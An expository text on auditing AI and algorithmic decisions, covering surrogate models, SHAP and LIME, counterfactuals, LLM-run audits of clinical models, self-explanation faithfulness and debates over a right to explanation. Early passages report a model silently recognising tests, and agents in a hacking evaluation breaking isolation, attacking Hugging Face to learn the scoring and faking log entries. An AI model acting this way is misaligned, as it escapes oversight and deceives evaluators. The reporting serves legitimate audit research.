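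White-box tools can still reveal things that don't appear in a model's output. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that turns internal activity into written descriptions, and found signs that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Together, the 2026 comparisons support using such tools to help decide what to test next, but they don't show that white-box access is better for every audit.

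### The access outsiders get

Developers worry that outside auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They add that financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules.

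In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they couldn't query the main model but had a large collection of records.

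OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimated this covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

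With these records, the investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but they couldn't rerun an agent with one thing changed. For example, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and an auditor who could query the model might have given it a solvable version of the same task to see whether it still cheated. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

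The records weren't completely reliable, because agents had faked some of the entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. METR couldn't rule out that it had sometimes lied.

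METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and wrote that OpenAI had been forthcoming. It said that the report noted any removals by OpenAI that were important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its wording, though it stood by its conclusions. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between a few evaluators who work inside a company with extensive access and a larger number of outsiders who are more independent but see less. The investigators couldn't trace how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, because the agreed questions didn't include this.

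## Can testing give a person an understanding of the system?

If the lender keeps its points table secret but tells each applicant their score, an auditor who knows that the points add up can reconstruct the table from seven queries. One query describes an applicant in the lowest band for all three facts, and each of the other six moves a single fact into a higher band. The auditor then understands the system about as well as the staff who wrote it.

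This works because the table is short and the auditor knew its form. A large neural network has no short table to recover, so the auditor has to turn the query results into a simpler description. The common descriptions are surrogate models, feature-importance scores and counterfactual explanations, and each leaves out something different.

### Surrogate models

To build a surrogate model, the auditor might send 10,000 applications to the lender's network, record the scores, and fit a small decision tree or a formula to those scores. A common measure of how well the surrogate $g$ matches the target model $f$ is

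$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the target's average score. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than giving every applicant the average.

A short surrogate model helps a person predict the target system's outputs, but it may reach them by different steps. Suppose everyone in the auditor's sample who lives in the north earns over £40,000 and everyone in the south earns less. A decision tree that splits on income will then match a neural network that uses only the postcode on every case in the sample. The two will disagree when someone with a high income applies from the south.

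A surrogate can also match the network well on average but miss what the auditor is looking for. If the network declines everyone from a district that supplies 0.5% of applicants, a surrogate without that rule can still match the network's decisions 99.5% of the time.

### Feature-importance scores

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, describe one decision at a time. Both give each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Take a model that estimates the chance of repayment from two facts:

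| | Some late payments | No late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10% | 30% |
| High income | 20% | 80% |

An applicant with a high income and no late payments gets 80%. SHAP compares this with a reference case, here an applicant with neither advantage, who gets 10%. It then divides the 70-point difference between the two facts by adding them in every possible order. Adding the high income first raises the estimate by 10 points, and adding it second raises it by 50, so its score is the average:

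$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-30) = 30.$$

The clean payment record gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(30-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-20) = 40$, and the two scores add up to 70. (In practice SHAP usually averages over many reference cases and, with many features, only estimates the result.)

LIME fits a small surrogate around the one applicant. As Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, describe it, LIME recodes nearby cases as yes-or-no features and approximates the model with a linear formula. The closer a case is to the applicant, the more it counts. If the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, cases that differ in one fact have ½ and the case that differs in both has ¼, the best-fitting formula is roughly

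$$\text{estimate} = -8 + 37 \times \text{high income} + 47 \times \text{no late payments}.$$

This gives the applicant 76%, which is close to 80%. It gives someone with neither advantage −8%, which is impossible, but LIME is designed to fit well only near the applicant.

Neither method needs to follow the model's calculations to produce these scores, though they look like a trace of the decision because they assign parts of the output to parts of the input. The scores are also easy to misread. Someone told that income contributed 30 points might expect the applicant to get 50% with a low income. The model would give 30%, because a high income matters more for people with a clean payment record.

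The scores also depend on choices that the applicant may never hear about. If the reference case for SHAP is somebody who also has a high income but has paid late, income gets a score of 0 and the payment record gets all 60 points of the difference. With LIME, income's score is 30 if all four cases count equally and approaches 50 as the neighbourhood narrows. All of these scores are correct for the same model under each method's rules, and a lender that wanted to play down a feature could pick whichever setting suited it.

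### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision by describing a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The applicant with 45 points earns £30,000, has paid late twice and has an old account. The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with one late payment instead of two, which would have given her 65 points. It could instead tell her that she would have got it with an income just over £40,000, which would have given her exactly 60.

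A counterfactual gives the applicant something to act on, and anyone with access to the model can check it with a single query. But it describes only one other case. An applicant who is told about income may never learn that late payments matter too. The lender also has to decide which change is smallest, and there is no obvious way to compare £10,000 with a late payment. In a pilot study reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 online workers preferred the nearest counterfactual, by the usual measure, in only 64% of cases.

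People may not learn much about the model from ordinary counterfactuals either. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly improve people's understanding of the model compared with a control group, but counterfactuals that gave a range of values did. This may be because a range such as "any income over £40,000" covers many applicants, while a single value such as "£40,001" covers one.

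### An audit of 32 clinical models

A language model can now query a system by itself and write such descriptions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how good these descriptions are, using models with known faults.

They used records of 19,435 stroke patients from a trial in the 1990s. On the 11,749 patients who joined earliest, they trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network, and two kinds that add up many small step-shaped rules. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. One version predicted death within six months and another predicted death or dependency, which made eight models. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy:

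- **An underestimated group.** One model's predictions of death were too low for women who had lost half their field of vision.
- **A reversed risk factor.** In another model, greater age lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it.
- **An implausible step.** In a third, the predicted risk of death dropped abruptly once systolic blood pressure passed 179.

Most of the flaws were large. The underestimation of groups and the steps changed the log-odds, the $z$ in the logistic formula, by 1, enough to turn a 50% risk into 27% or 73%.

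OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to send invented patients to the model and get back predictions, but it couldn't see the model's internals. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention planted flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first audit, and a program applied them.

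GPT-6 Astra's surrogates matched the models with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's standard formula. The surrogates' average error was 0.126 in log-odds, or about 3 percentage points for a patient whose risk is near 50%. GPT-6 Astra and the analyst both did worst on the neural networks. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of these networks raised the mean $R^2$ only from 0.947 to 0.951.

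GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Repeated audits of a model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply for itself. Neither result shows how well an auditor would do with a kind of flaw that nobody had announced.

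GPT-6 Astra also reported a great many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% failed, when they had expected at most 10%. They later sorted the failures by what the model actually did:

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: a real effect, but smaller than the check required | 412 |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
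| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find. Many of the real effects were tiny steps in models made up of steps. A doctor who wants to know whether a model is safe to use gains little from a list of twenty such steps.

The order of the list helped when a model had a planted flaw, which came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws. In those 21 audits, the top problem passed the check only six times, and 11 times it wasn't in the model at all. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has a planted flaw. Liu and Yang suggest letting a program check each report with further queries before a person reads it.

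The surrogate formulas were accurate partly because they were long. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's formula, and about 25 of the 128 multiplied two facts together. A doctor could use such a formula to work out one patient's risk, but would struggle to say which patients it gives odd results for.

Even a correct account of a model can be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the eight original models that would surprise a doctor. Liu and Yang tested these relationships on the patients who joined the trial later, and 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts. A relationship held only if it was statistically significant, so some of the others may be real but weak. Liu and Yang also tested 17 well-established relationships the same way, and all of them held.

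An ordinary statistical search of the patient data produced a shorter list of 101 candidates, of which 28% held. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that failed a check on the training data, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%. The models had learned a lot of noise, so an accurate description of them included that noise.

### Can people predict the model?

Liu and Yang didn't test whether anyone could use the descriptions. To find out whether a description gives people understanding, researchers have to ask them to do something with it, such as predict the model's next output or notice when it is wrong.

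*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. The researchers chose the apartments so that nearly all the predictions were the same in every group.

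In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious error. The model added \$350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

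Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula was distracting people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. The warning did more to help people catch the error than an accurate account of the model. There is still little evidence that explanations help people find a model's mistakes, according to *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026).

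Apartment prices are familiar, so people may partly rely on what they already know. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, chose a task where that was impossible. They showed 200 people wiggly lines and asked how an AI would classify each one. The rule was simple: a peak in one particular stretch meant class A, and a valley meant class B. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere looked much the same, so people needed the coloured heatmap, which marked the stretch that mattered but not whether it held a peak or a valley. (There was no real AI, which let the researchers know exactly how accurate each heatmap was.)

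Participants practised on 20 lines and learned the right answer after each. They then predicted the answers for 20 more without feedback. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area so that it only partly overlapped the right stretch.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
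| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect heatmaps, the average combines the scores of two very different groups. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the rest were close to guessing. People still have to work out what matters in the area a heatmap highlights.

Of the 23 people who predicted well, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong rule, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have found the pattern hard to put into words. Others may have learned to predict without knowing the rule, as a loan officer might after watching ten thousand decisions.

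Participants' sense of having understood the AI was a poor guide to how well they could predict it. Among those given the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted barely better than chance. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed. Every participant got a heatmap, so the experiment can't show how much better a perfect one is than none. It also tested only one artificial rule, with a few minutes of practice. Still, real models are usually more complicated than this one, and real heatmaps are seldom known to be correct.

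### A language model's own reasons

When a language model explains an answer in ordinary words, the explanation is itself output. The model may have produced the answer in some other way, so the explanation may not help a person understand the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the answer, and that both the answer and the explanation can vary from one run to the next.

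An auditor can test an explanation by asking what else would follow if it were true. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two patients has heart disease. Five other language models tried to predict the answer to the second question from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation. If $a_0$ is their accuracy without it and $a_1$ is their accuracy with it, the explanation's value is

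$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0},$$

the share of possible improvement that it delivers. Going from 70% to 79%, for example, scores 30%.

The explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores between 11% and 37%, but explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer helped nearly as much. For the GPT-5 models, they scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for a model's own explanations. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model could have produced, and only a small part from information the model has about itself.

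Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so this single matched pair showed that the stated principle had not determined its choice.

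The predictors in this study were language models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related one. When they also read its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the rise in confidence may come from looking at the question a second time. One participant changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the new question.

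When Hong and Roth used language models as judges instead of people, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one, averaged over three models' explanations. On the questions that people had also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An automated test of this kind is therefore weak evidence of how much a person would gain from the explanations.

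Language models can also do well on such tests while barely using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a text classifier would label new texts. On several datasets, the models were right more than 70% of the time with no explanations or examples, apparently because they were good at the labelling task themselves. When the researchers hid the labels' names to prevent this, the best "explanation" was one that just revealed the names. Mayne and colleagues guard against part of this problem by measuring only how much an explanation improves on predictions made without it.

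### What it costs to check an explanation

An honest explanation can save an auditor queries. The auditor needed six queries to find the cut-off of the lender whose only rule is an income cut-off at one of 64 values. If the lender tells a declined applicant the lowest income it would have accepted, one query is enough. *XAudit* (2022) reports large savings in experiments, though in theory the savings vary widely with the type of explanation and the models the auditor has to consider.

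A lender that wants to look fair has a reason to give misleading explanations, so someone has to check them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied auditors who receive a random sample of cases, each with its decision and its explanation. An explanation like LIME's applies to a neighbourhood around one applicant, so the auditor needs to see other applicants from that neighbourhood to test it. If the neighbourhood contains one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will include about one.

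The number of cases needed provably grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest neighbourhood, and with many features, neighbourhoods can be tiny. In one artificial example with $d$ features, a linear explanation of certain cases was either wrong for at least a sixth of its neighbourhood or covered at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases, which is less than one in a billion when there are 20 features.

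An auditor who can invent applications has an advantage, because they can send all their queries to the neighbourhood the explanation covers. But the lender has to say where that neighbourhood ends, and explanations often leave this out. SHAP scores don't correspond to any clear neighbourhood, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's analysis doesn't cover them.

Checking can be hard even for someone who has the complete rules. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, considers decisions that later facts can overturn. For example, a lender approves an applicant because of a stable income and low debt, withdraws the approval after learning of a recent default, and restores it when someone guarantees the loan. Stable income and low debt were therefore not a lasting reason for approval. If no facts beyond these four can come up, adding the guarantor makes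 the reason lasting, because the approval then stands with or without the default. Li calls such a set of facts a robust core.

The difficulty of checking a proposed core, or of finding the smallest one, depends on the decision:

| Decision | Checking a proposed core | Deciding whether a core of a given size exists |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Fast | NP-complete |
| Approval | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

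"Fast" means that the time grows only moderately with the length of the rules. For an approval, a single combination of later facts that reverses the decision refutes a proposed core. But every known method of confirming a core can require a search that doubles in length with each additional fact. The bottom right entry is thought to be even harder, because a machine that could check any proposed core instantly might still have to check an enormous number of them.

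These results describe the worst case. Li also examined decision trees for credit, income and breast cancer data, each using at most 12 yes-or-no facts, so a computer could try all 4,096 or fewer combinations. The smallest core typically had two to four facts and never more than five, which is short enough for an applicant to read. In rules that Li designed to be difficult, the smallest core included half of all the facts.

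## When is testing enough, and when is an explanation owed?

Test results can be enough to decide whether anyone should use a system. Someone the system has turned down usually wants to know whether the decision about her was right and what she can do about it, and she can't learn either from a table of error rates. Much of the disagreement about explanations is between people who have different questions in mind.

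### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still uncertain why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge AI systems the way they judge such drugs. His argument, as Taylor (2023) summarises it in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is that many well-supported treatments have no good explanation even when no computer is involved, so it is misguided to demand one for every automated recommendation.

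London adds that doctors have harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, because in theory removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors often don't, and in those cases a trial is better evidence than a theory.

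Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths. Suppose a neural network finds 95% of the cancers in a set of scans, and a simpler, readable model finds 90%, with the same number of false alarms. If 100 of the people scanned have cancer, a hospital that chooses the readable model will miss five more of them. London thinks nobody should accept such losses without good evidence that patients benefit in some other way.

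London doesn't think one good test result is enough. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and he wants similar limits for AI. Developers would test a system for a specific task on data from varied settings and compare it with existing care in a trial, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. He applies this to the model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The model was right about who was likely to die under normal care, but nobody had tested whether it could predict who would die without the extra treatment that asthmatics got. In his view, the danger was using the model for an untested purpose. Being able to read the model could make such use more likely, because people easily mistake a plausible association for a cause.

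Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretable models as a means to something else, such as grounds for trusting an output, a way to find discrimination, or help when a doctor and a model disagree. Krishnan thinks there are often other ways to get these. For example, an auditor can check whether a lender approves two groups at the same rate by measuring the gap.

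The comparison with drugs works less well for loans. A patient takes aspirin for her own benefit and can stop. A lender uses its model for its own benefit, and an applicant can't get a loan without being scored. A trial might show that the model reduces defaults, but not whether the lender had a good reason to refuse a particular applicant.

Trials also give little evidence about settings unlike the ones they covered. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that they work elsewhere, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with them. A doctor who can see that a model relies on the brand of scanner can doubt it before it fails at the next hospital. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against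 opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### Models that people can read

London's argument matters most when a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this happens less often than people assume. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

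Rudin points out that an explanation added afterwards can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, one could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it matches in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten gets a false account of the decision on her application, and she can't tell from the explanation that it is false. Rudin also says that when the data are tables of meaningful facts about each person, complicated models often predict no better than simple ones.

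Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. A computer-generated rule predicts about as well using only age, sex and prior offences. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can compare this rule with his own record and notice if the court has counted an offence he didn't commit. He can also object to its use of sex and age, which he could hardly do if he didn't know it used them.

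Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also prefer readable models to explanations added afterwards, which they think have very little value for lawmakers. But they expect readable models to be less accurate in some cases, and want lawmakers to openly acknowledge this loss of accuracy.

Testing can show whether a readable model performs worse than an opaque one. A lender, for example, can train a points table and a neural network on the same records and compare them on applications not used in training. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one does equally well. London would have little reason to object, since patients would be no worse off. Loan applications look more like Rudin's examples, and medical scans look more like London's. No existing points table can do the work of a large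 language model.

People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the formula were worse at catching a serious error than people who didn't.

### Why are these the rules?

A rule can be easy to understand and still seem odd. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser, instead of using the one that came with the computer, stayed longer in their jobs. Anyone can understand a hiring rule based on this finding, but it is hard to say whether an employer should use it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable if people can't grasp its rules, and nonintuitive if they can grasp the rules but can't see why those rules should hold. Publishing a readable model makes it less inscrutable, but doesn't explain why browser choice should predict how long someone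 stays.

People who call for readable models usually expect experts to check the rules against what they already know. This worked for the pneumonia model because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had instead linked skin cancer to a lower risk, it would have been much less clear whether this was a mistake or a discovery. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody expected, and intuition is worst at judging those patterns.

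People also find it too easy to make up a story that fits. For example, researchers discovered that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. This seems to make sense because wolves live in snowy places, but the reverse would have sounded just as plausible. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up.

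Some computer scientists would keep any rule that isn't obviously wrong, while some legal scholars would reject any rule without an intuitive justification, at least if it disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas object that both groups would decide the strange cases by default, without examining them.

They would ask developers to document their choices instead. Suppose a credit union and a predatory lender use the same model to predict who will default. The credit union sends everyone with a predicted risk between 40% and 60% to a loan officer for the final decision. The predatory lender uses the predictions to find people in poor districts who will accept very high interest rates. An auditor with full white-box access to both models would find no difference.

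Selbst and Barocas want records of what the developers tried to predict, which data they collected, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how staff use the outputs. Companies could publish these records, or keep them private until a regulator or court asks for them. If a model harmed one racial group more than others, a court could use the records to check whether the company had passed over an equally good model that did less harm.

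Developers have an interest in making their choices look careful, so an auditor would have to check such records too, by querying the model and questioning the staff.

### Challenging a decision

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to score its teachers, and schools fired some of them partly because of their scores. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't realistically avoid. Without explanations, they can't plan around the rules, object when someone applies the rules wrongly, or have an informed say in what the rules should be. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy.

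Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that audits aren't enough, even if they reveal unfair treatment and cost less than explanations. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the rejections might be illegal discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence wouldn't have known what to make of it. To judge whether "red" was a fair reason to reject them, they would have needed to know what the test was supposed to measure and why that mattered for the job.

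Another of Vredenburgh's examples shows how little explanation may be needed. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. It treated a person's yearly income as if it had been earned evenly through the year. A fruit picker who earned A\$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would be credited with A\$1,000 every fortnight, so her claims for the months without work would look false. Anyone who hears about the averaging can see the mistake. But she couldn't see it from a debt notice, and from an auditor's report that 20% of notices were wrong, she would learn only that hers might be. After public campaigns described the method, people were able to correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

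Under Vredenburgh's proposal, institutions would have to describe their main rules and the reasons for them, and provide experts free of charge, much as welfare offices used to assign caseworkers. They wouldn't have to trace every decision. If a system is so complex that even a rough description would mislead, the stakes determine whether an institution may use it. For low-stakes decisions, there is no right to an explanation. When a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, institutions may not use opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. For benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough as long as all the competitors are equally well informed.

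Taylor doubts that institutions can provide the explanations people need. It may be impossible to find out which facts made the difference to a complex model's decision. Even when it is possible, people often want to know why those facts mattered. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that her short loan history counted against her. It may have mattered because people with long histories have shown that they repay, or just because they tend to be rich. The second possibility is arguably less fair, but a program doesn't have reasons of its own that would settle which one is correct. Taylor suggests judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify acting against it, whatever the cause.

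This is a good case for letting regulators act on test results, but it does less for individuals. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect their autonomy. Even if a lender's approval rates were equal, a clerk could still have mistyped one applicant's income. The people who built the model also had reasons for their choices. The kind of documentation that Selbst and Barocas propose could show why they included loan history, though perhaps not how a large network used it.

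Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this serves them better than transparency about the algorithm. A lender could then defend a refusal by pointing to the applicant's unpaid debts, even if nobody understood its neural network. But the debts may have had nothing to do with the network's decision. If the lender allows queries, an auditor can test this by resubmitting the application without the debts. If the network still declines it, the debts weren't necessary for the refusal, though they may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

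### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

In 2018, a committee of the House of Lords said that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life was unacceptable unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody asks this much of people. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but can't describe the mental processes that led to it, and a loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes without knowing it.

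Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they disagree with others about what an explanation should contain. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, we explain that she wants to save money for a house. A complete record of her brain activity would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone understand why she stayed in. Similarly, they think an applicant should get the few considerations that mattered most, in terms she can use, rather than a description of the network's internal workings.

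Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as follows and rejects it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

The second step is doubtful even if the first is true. If committees and neural networks are both opaque, one could ask for more transparency from both. There are also reasons to treat them differently. People have a right to privacy that software lacks. One loan officer's prejudice affects only the applicants who meet that officer, while a fault in a widely used model can affect millions. And when a machine fails because of a technical detail, engineers need an explanation at that level, which a reason like Mary's doesn't provide. In a later paper, Zerilli considers when an automated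 decision needs a deeper explanation than a reason of that kind.

People may also overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think we object to opaque algorithms more than to opaque judges and doctors because we wrongly believe we know how people decide. This might be a reason to test human decisions more, without testing algorithms any less.

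A machine's stated reasons are also easier to check than a person's, because an auditor can rerun a loan model but not a loan officer. If a lender uses a model, it therefore seems fair to accept an explanation no more detailed than a loan officer's, but to insist that someone be able to test that explanation.

### Four purposes

The arguments above conflict less once one asks what the test or explanation is for.

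| Purpose | Are test results enough? | Arguments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harm | Usually, if the tests represent real use | London, Krishnan, Taylor |
| Contesting a decision | Sometimes, but the person has to know what to test | Vredenburgh, Rudin, Zerilli and colleagues |
| Assigning blame | No, because blame depends on what people knew and chose | Selbst and Barocas |
| Repairing a fault | They can show that a repair worked, but not always what to repair | Rudin |

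A regulator can discover the 8-point gap between groups at the lender whose model used postcodes from approval rates alone. But a declined applicant from the south of the city needs to know that her postcode counted against her before she can argue that it shouldn't have. A court deciding whether the lender's staff are to blame would want to know whether they had measured the gap, and whether they had rejected a model that had no such gap and predicted defaults equally well.

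An engineer could repair the points table by deleting a row, while in a neural network other facts might still reveal where someone lives. Either way, the engineer would have to measure the gap again afterwards. (O'Neil, who thinks an audit is for finding harm, would leave this work to someone other than the auditor.)

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is mainly about test results. An independent auditor must check a hiring tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor reports the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's rate, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them.

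The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Employers must tell applicants in advance that they use the tool and which characteristics it assesses, but they don't have to explain a rejection.

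The city's rules also apply only if the tool's output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, had no such tool, or decided that theirs didn't count.

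The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The city's helpline failed to direct three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the right place. Complaints are also a weak basis for enforcement if applicants don't know that a tool rejected them.

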